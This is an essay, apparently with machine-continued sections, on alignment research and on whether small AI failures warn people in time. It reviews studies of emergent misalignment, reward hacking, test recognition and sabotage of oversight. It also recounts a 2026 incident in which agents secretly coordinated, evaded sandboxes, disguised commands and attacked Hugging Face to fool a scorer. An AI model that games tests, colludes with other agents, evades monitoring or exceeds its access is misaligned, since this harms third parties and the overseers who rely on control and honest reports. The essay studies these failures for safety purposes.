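In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed that people practise on "narrowly superhuman" models, which have absorbed more information about some subject than the people supervising them. One of her examples was getting GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could. The model had been trained on a huge amount of medical text, but it might still repeat a common mistake because the mistake was a likely continuation of the text. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge could train the model to use what it had learned. Researchers could have people without medical training try this, then ask doctors to judge the results.

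Her proposal does well on the first two conditions. Supervising a system that knows more than you do is a problem with GPT-3 and would be with a superintelligence, and greater capability makes it worse. The third condition is harder to meet, because GPT-3 was not capable enough to give good answers only when its supervisors were checking.

In comments MIRI published on a draft of the proposal, Yudkowsky was hopeful about it mainly because it drew attention to a larger problem, that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. The model plainly contained medical knowledge, but people could not find that knowledge or tell the model to apply it. He had more hope for methods that looked for the knowledge inside the network than for methods that only put pressure on it from outside. Rewarding answers that doctors approve of might make a weak model honest but make a strong one good at pleasing doctors.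 A way to read the knowledge inside a model could remain useful even if the model's answers were misleading.

### The toy setting

Practice on weak systems can also produce the kind of evidence that sceptics have asked for. In a forum discussion, a commenter who managed a software team for safety-critical systems asked people to show him an early general AI "that turns evil" in "a toy but realistic environment". He wanted it to be built with current research methods, and he wanted a technical reason to expect the same behaviour in larger and more complex settings. He suggested including tempting escape routes that were really traps. Programs that gamed their rewards did not impress him, because he thought they showed only that software can have bugs, which engineers know how to handle.

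Since 2025 several teams have done something close to what he asked. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training. They used 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

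The original study had two control groups of models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group misbehaved broadly on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misbehavior. Betley and colleagues suggested that it mattered whether an innocent motive could explain the answers.

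In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward gives the model no example to copy.

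Wang and colleagues then compared features inside GPT-4o before and after the training. One feature that became more active normally responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. The suggested explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Characters who would give bad advice about cars tend to be bad in other ways, so training that strengthens them affects much more than advice about cars. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

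This explanation is a partial answer to the sceptic's demand for a technical reason. Developers also pretrain stronger models on human writing, which is full of villains, so the same cause could operate in them. The effect occurs in both weak and stronger models. Wang and colleagues found it in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and they cite a study in which a much smaller model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

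*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. This may be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made that version about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

A more general criticism is that a small reported rate of misalignment may reflect the grading or the strangeness of the training data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and design, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Training on harmless but crude material about bodily functions gave 4.5%. When they changed only how another AI graded one set of answers, the measured rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many studies also use about 50 questions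 or fewer.

Some reported rates are too high for this to be a likely explanation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models of the standard kind, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. Each rate comes from 1,344 answers to 168 prompts outside the training subject. These rates are not directly comparable with Gupta and colleagues' 5.9%, because the models and grading were different, but the gap is large.

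### Remedies that pass the standard tests

Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the model that had been trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that such remedies work on the usual questions, but also changed the questions slightly to resemble the harmful training data. They asked models trained on insecure code to write each answer as Python code. They also trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, and compared its answer to someone bored on a road trip with its answer to someone bored on a fishing trip.

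| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue from the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, recipes including 20% poisonous fish dishes (boredom question) | 0% | 8.7% |
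| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

These results show that a change of conditions can make a test miss a problem even when the model isn't scheming. A developer could ask thousands more of the standard questions and still not find it. In the last row, asking for insecure code for teaching did not fully prevent the misalignment in GPT-4.1, which weakens one of the original study's controls. In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate with the teaching cue was only 0.3%, so this result may depend on the model.

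The remedies still helped. Ten thousand ordinary conversations made misaligned answers rare even with the cue. But developers would need to know which cues to try, and that requires knowing what was wrong with the training data.

### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

No company would deliberately train its assistant on insecure code. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly objects that earlier demonstrations of reward hacking typically relied on artificial interventions, such as asking a model to cheat or training it on chosen examples of cheating. It reports that cheating learned in a simple task spread to unfamiliar tasks, even in weak models.

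Anthropic's study of November 2025, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, used the company's own coding tasks. The researchers told models about possible cheats, either in their instructions or in invented documents added to their training, and then rewarded them for passing tests. One cheat was to end the program before the tests could run. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to cheat pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and carried out sabotage. Preventing the cheating stopped this, as did varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

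Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the study with four openly available models. For comparison, they gave models the same training with the loopholes closed. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. It was clearest in a test where a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules and learns that it will gain influence if the colleague is caught. In the setting that used only invented documents, the most extreme model framed the colleague 65% of the time. Its average misalignment rate over six tests was only 12.8%, and the framing test accounted for about five-sixths of that.

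Size had no consistent effect. The larger of two models in one family was more misaligned when the researchers described the cheats in the instructions. In the other family, the largest model's misalignment increased little, and in one setup it fell below the baseline. These experiments don't show whether greater capability would remove the problem or make it worse.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, obtained a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail and a cheat would pass. In five training runs, misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. Misalignment stayed about equally low in runs where the model never learned to cheat and in runs that used inoculation prompting.

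Jose and Stastny then tried to protect the model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models without this protection. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, and the five unprotected runs scored 0.25 to 0.36. If the protection had no effect, the probability that its four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

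Anyone who had relied on the model's stated opinions would have expected the protection to work. Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour that they were meant to break. Inoculation prompting worked much better in their experiment, but they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can also leave a trigger behind. In one experiment, telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring back the character the original prompt had suppressed.

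Other results are milder still. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Together, these results show that cheating can spread to other kinds of misconduct, but how far depends on the model, the training and the test.

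### Whether repairs carry over

Researchers who can repair a failure in a weak system may hope that the repair will also work in a stronger one. The most systematic evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which studied ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and power seeking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model in runs of about 30 minutes, and using the scores to improve the next attempt.

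The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing a method. The best automated method beat the best human one for all seven, though the researchers, unlike the agents, could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

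A further experiment reversed the usual order by having a slightly weaker model repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

This is good evidence that capability alone does not undo a repair. But the small models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and a factor of 4.7 is modest. In the experiments where Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behaviour, the largest networks were at least 100 times the size of the smallest. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs would survive long training by reward on other tasks, the kind of training in which models learn to cheat.

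Their method needs a test that measures the failure, and the agents sometimes tried to cheat on that test. They did so in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more concerned about work that nobody can easily score. It warns that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a repair that has failed.

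Models have also become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a strong model than about a weak one. Anthropic has asked what could justify widely releasing a model that can do extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory. Chen and colleagues' results do not answer this question. A repair that carries over from one small model to another may be real in both, but a stronger model could get the same score by learning to behave well only when it is being tested.

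### Which failures meet the conditions

Specification gaming is the best candidate for predicting failure in stronger systems. It meets the first two conditions, and it has persisted from an agent steering a boat in a video game to models that repair real software. If a stronger model showed no reward hacking in tests, it would be reasonable to check whether it had recognised that it was being tested before concluding the problem had gone away.

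Goal misgeneralization meets the first condition whenever training never varies some important feature of the world. More varied training can fix a particular case, as it did in CoinRun, so a weak system's wrong goal is poor evidence that a stronger system will have the same one. It is better evidence that developers who check only familiar situations will miss any wrong goal the stronger system has.

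Emergent misalignment probably meets the first condition for any model that learns from human writing. The evidence on capability is mixed, and some models barely show the effect. It is reasonable to expect narrow bad training to have wider effects in stronger models, but not to predict how large they will be from the rates in today's experiments.

Most ordinary coding errors and misunderstandings don't meet the conditions, however many people they harm. No weak system has shown the treacherous turn in Bostrom's story either, because the system would need both a lasting goal of its own and the power to act on it once people could no longer intervene. The laboratory results make parts of that story more plausible, since models trained by ordinary methods have deceived people and sabotaged oversight. The results don't show that a stronger model would keep up the deception until it could take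 control.

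## Whether small failures lead people to prepare

Even when a failure is good evidence about stronger systems, it changes nothing unless someone notices it, understands it and acts on it. Many people who are optimistic about AI hope for a warning shot, a failure that does limited harm and shows that a much larger one is possible, and they expect companies and governments to prepare once they have seen it. If they are right, starting friendliness research late is less dangerous than it looks, provided the warning leaves enough time to do it.

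### Smoke and fire alarms

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that people will ever agree that the time to act has come. He starts with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

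Yudkowsky concludes that the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people can leave without embarrassment when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He expects the signs of human-level AI to be ambiguous, like the smoke. Whenever a program does something impressive, experts can reply that the task was easier than it looked, which was largely true of chess. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

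One reader objected that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Companies and governments could likewise agree in advance how they will respond to a particular event. They could still dispute the evidence that it had happened, but they would have less to argue about at the time.

Yudkowsky's argument is also about signs that human-level AI is near, which are harder to interpret than signs that an existing system is dangerous. A company can be certain that its agents broke into someone's computers and still not know how close human-level AI is.

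### The pandemic as a practice run

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, thinks Covid was a fair test of whether governments act on warnings, and that they failed it. In early 2021 he advised people to do all they could to improve policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. Covid had killed millions of people, and he thought the obvious response was to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He reported that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". Few people profit from gain-of-function research, whereas enormous sums depend on AI, so if governments would not restrict that research after a pandemic, he saw little hope that they would restrict AI after a smaller shock.

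His readers offered counterexamples. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they prepared for the year 2000 computer bug before it did any harm. The United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Another reader suggested that a warning might persuade AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing.

These cases show that Soares's pessimism is too general, but the problems in them had known remedies, such as correcting a two-digit date. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence friendly, so a frightened government could give researchers more time but could not order a solution.

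Preparation also affects whether people recognise a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how its writer had spent years working out what a talking computer would imply, and immediately understood the importance of ChatGPT. It argues that earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening.

### Near-misses and air crashes

Near-misses are warnings, but they can make people less careful. In an experiment Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, volunteers rated a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck much more highly than one whose mission had failed, although both had made the same decisions. In another experiment, volunteers controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened. Those who knew that earlier drives had ended safely in similar conditions were more willing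 to take the risk.

A lucky escape justifies very little extra confidence. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a fault causes a disaster one time in 10 or one time in 100. If the fault occurs three times without a disaster, the chance that the one-in-10 figure is correct falls only from 50% to about 43%, and the engineer has also learned that the fault keeps occurring.

Commercial aviation shows that an industry can learn from near-misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA started a confidential service where any pilot could report such events. The maker of the Therac-25, by contrast, told hospitals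 it knew of no similar accidents.

American law also requires an investigation of every airline crash, and the investigators do not need the airline's permission. They recommend changes, and the regulator decides whether to make them compulsory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes learning from such systems, which collect data on accidents and near-misses and look for their underlying causes. Even a good system can be slow. After a fuel tank exploded on a flight from New York in 1996, the regulator took 12 years to require airlines to reduce the flammable vapour in such tanks.

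### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest warning from AI so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could really do. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

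*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures time horizons, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

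Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text that proved it had succeeded. The test's designers had made mistakes that left some tasks impossible, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the correct text for any task. But they had read about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

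OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The attack gained them nothing.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators had inferred that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. The explanation from Wijk and colleagues is better supported, because they had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and private reasoning. However, they spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on other AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any important removals.

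#### The warnings before the warning

OpenAI had received smaller warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

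This resembles the case of the two airlines in 1974 more closely than the overconfidence that Dillon and Tinsley studied. The leaders who handled the crash did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Instead, the company learned of the attack a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

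### From the lagoon to the swarm

OpenAI illustrates its account with the CoastRunners boat, a fair comparison because both are cases of specification gaming. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, just as it had rewarded the boat for circling.

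The boat, however, found its lagoon by trial and error, without any model of how it was being scored. The agents in July reasoned about how their scorer worked, and they went to great lengths because they reasoned wrongly. They also tried to disguise their actions. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent successfully made one command look like another, though only on a small scale.

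The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as specification gaming. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, which would make no sense for an agent trying only to maximise its own score. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to communicate during training that allowed them to work together, then picked up goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another sent it the word "GO", which it treated as permission.

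Some evidence is also reassuring. A few agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary user's assistant would do this, but much better evidence of what can happen inside an AI company, where developers test their strongest models with fewer safeguards.

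### Whether another clear warning will come

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she had expected a few separate escapes and an attempt to steal answers. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved one agent editing its tests or finding an answer file. She felt July's attack was more than halfway from such cases to AI taking control, first of the company that built it. She fears agents could soon run hidden operations inside such a company, recruit its newer models and weaken its monitoring, while governments come to depend on the same systems.

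This fraction is her personal impression, and the next steps are her forecast. But her reason for doubting that people will get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late" does not depend on the exact timing. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried to hide from people might leave much less evidence, and a company might conceal what it found.

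Bostrom's story leaves out the stage when agents are bad at hiding, and other failures may still come to light during that stage. The attack was not the first warning of its kind. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about it was new, and asks why it attracted so much attention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

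People who agreed on the facts of the attack still disagreed about its significance. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, dismissed talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company for putting growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero.

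*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that the best warning would be a capable model subverting security in a way that only makes sense if it is misaligned and trying to escape. The July agents subverted security to pass a test, so all three interpretations remain possible. Yudkowsky was right that people could dispute what the warning signs meant. He was too pessimistic if he expected this to stop people from acting, because several companies acted.

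### What companies did

On August 18 OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On August 31 Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a controlled slowdown of the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. On September 29 six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

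The companies lose time and money when they pause, so these pauses are more than public relations. But in February, five months before the attack, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It no longer intended to stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old promise settled the response before an emergency, much as a fire drill does. Anthropic still paused some work in August without that promise, but if it decides case by case, it can also choose to continue.

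OpenAI's repairs dealt with both the particular fault and part of the general problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Stronger sandboxes address the security issue. To address the misaligned strategies, OpenAI is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It also now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

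On September 20 another agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint against OpenAI, the company detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the complaint is accurate, either OpenAI did not treat the escape as severe or its new procedure failed within a month. The company then paused training of its most capable models again.

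Fast detection was an improvement on July, when the agents had days to work. But the escape supports the view of researchers, reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Training models to stop when a task is impossible addresses more of the underlying problem, though it may also teach a strong model which behaviour its developers are looking for.

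### What governments did

Illinois had signed a law on AI audits before the attack, so the law was not a response to it. In Washington, the warning led mostly to proposals. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents and asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by government. A month later, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) still described Congress and the president as far from agreement and proposed a commission like the one that followed the September 11 attacks.

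In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block the most dangerous models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes one legal expert who called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a bill already before the House of Representatives. According to Tom's Hardware, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and a federal judge would have to agree. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below both thresholds. It would matter under such a law only if an evaluator could show that it was a sign of much worse harm, and people disagree about whether warning shots are such signs.

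California sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. These claims are unproven, and most of the incidents may have been minor. If the numbers are right, OpenAI's public reports left out about two-thirds of the incidents.

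Three members of Congress from both parties proposed a remedy for this on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies to report incidents and give the government emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The sponsors had published an outline but were still working on the text.

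Compulsory reporting would bring AI closer to aviation, but investigators would also need access that companies could not withdraw. Wijk and colleagues admit that while writing their report they worried it might discourage companies from inviting researchers in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the kind of access crash investigators have, and for a law requiring it if companies refuse.

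Better reporting would help researchers find general problems, but someone would still have to solve them. A California bill comes closest to addressing this. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) says it would require major developers to spend a fixed share of their research on safety and have outsiders verify it. The money might still go mostly to stronger sandboxes, unless the law or the companies reserve some of it for the harder problem of what a model will do when no sandbox can hold it.
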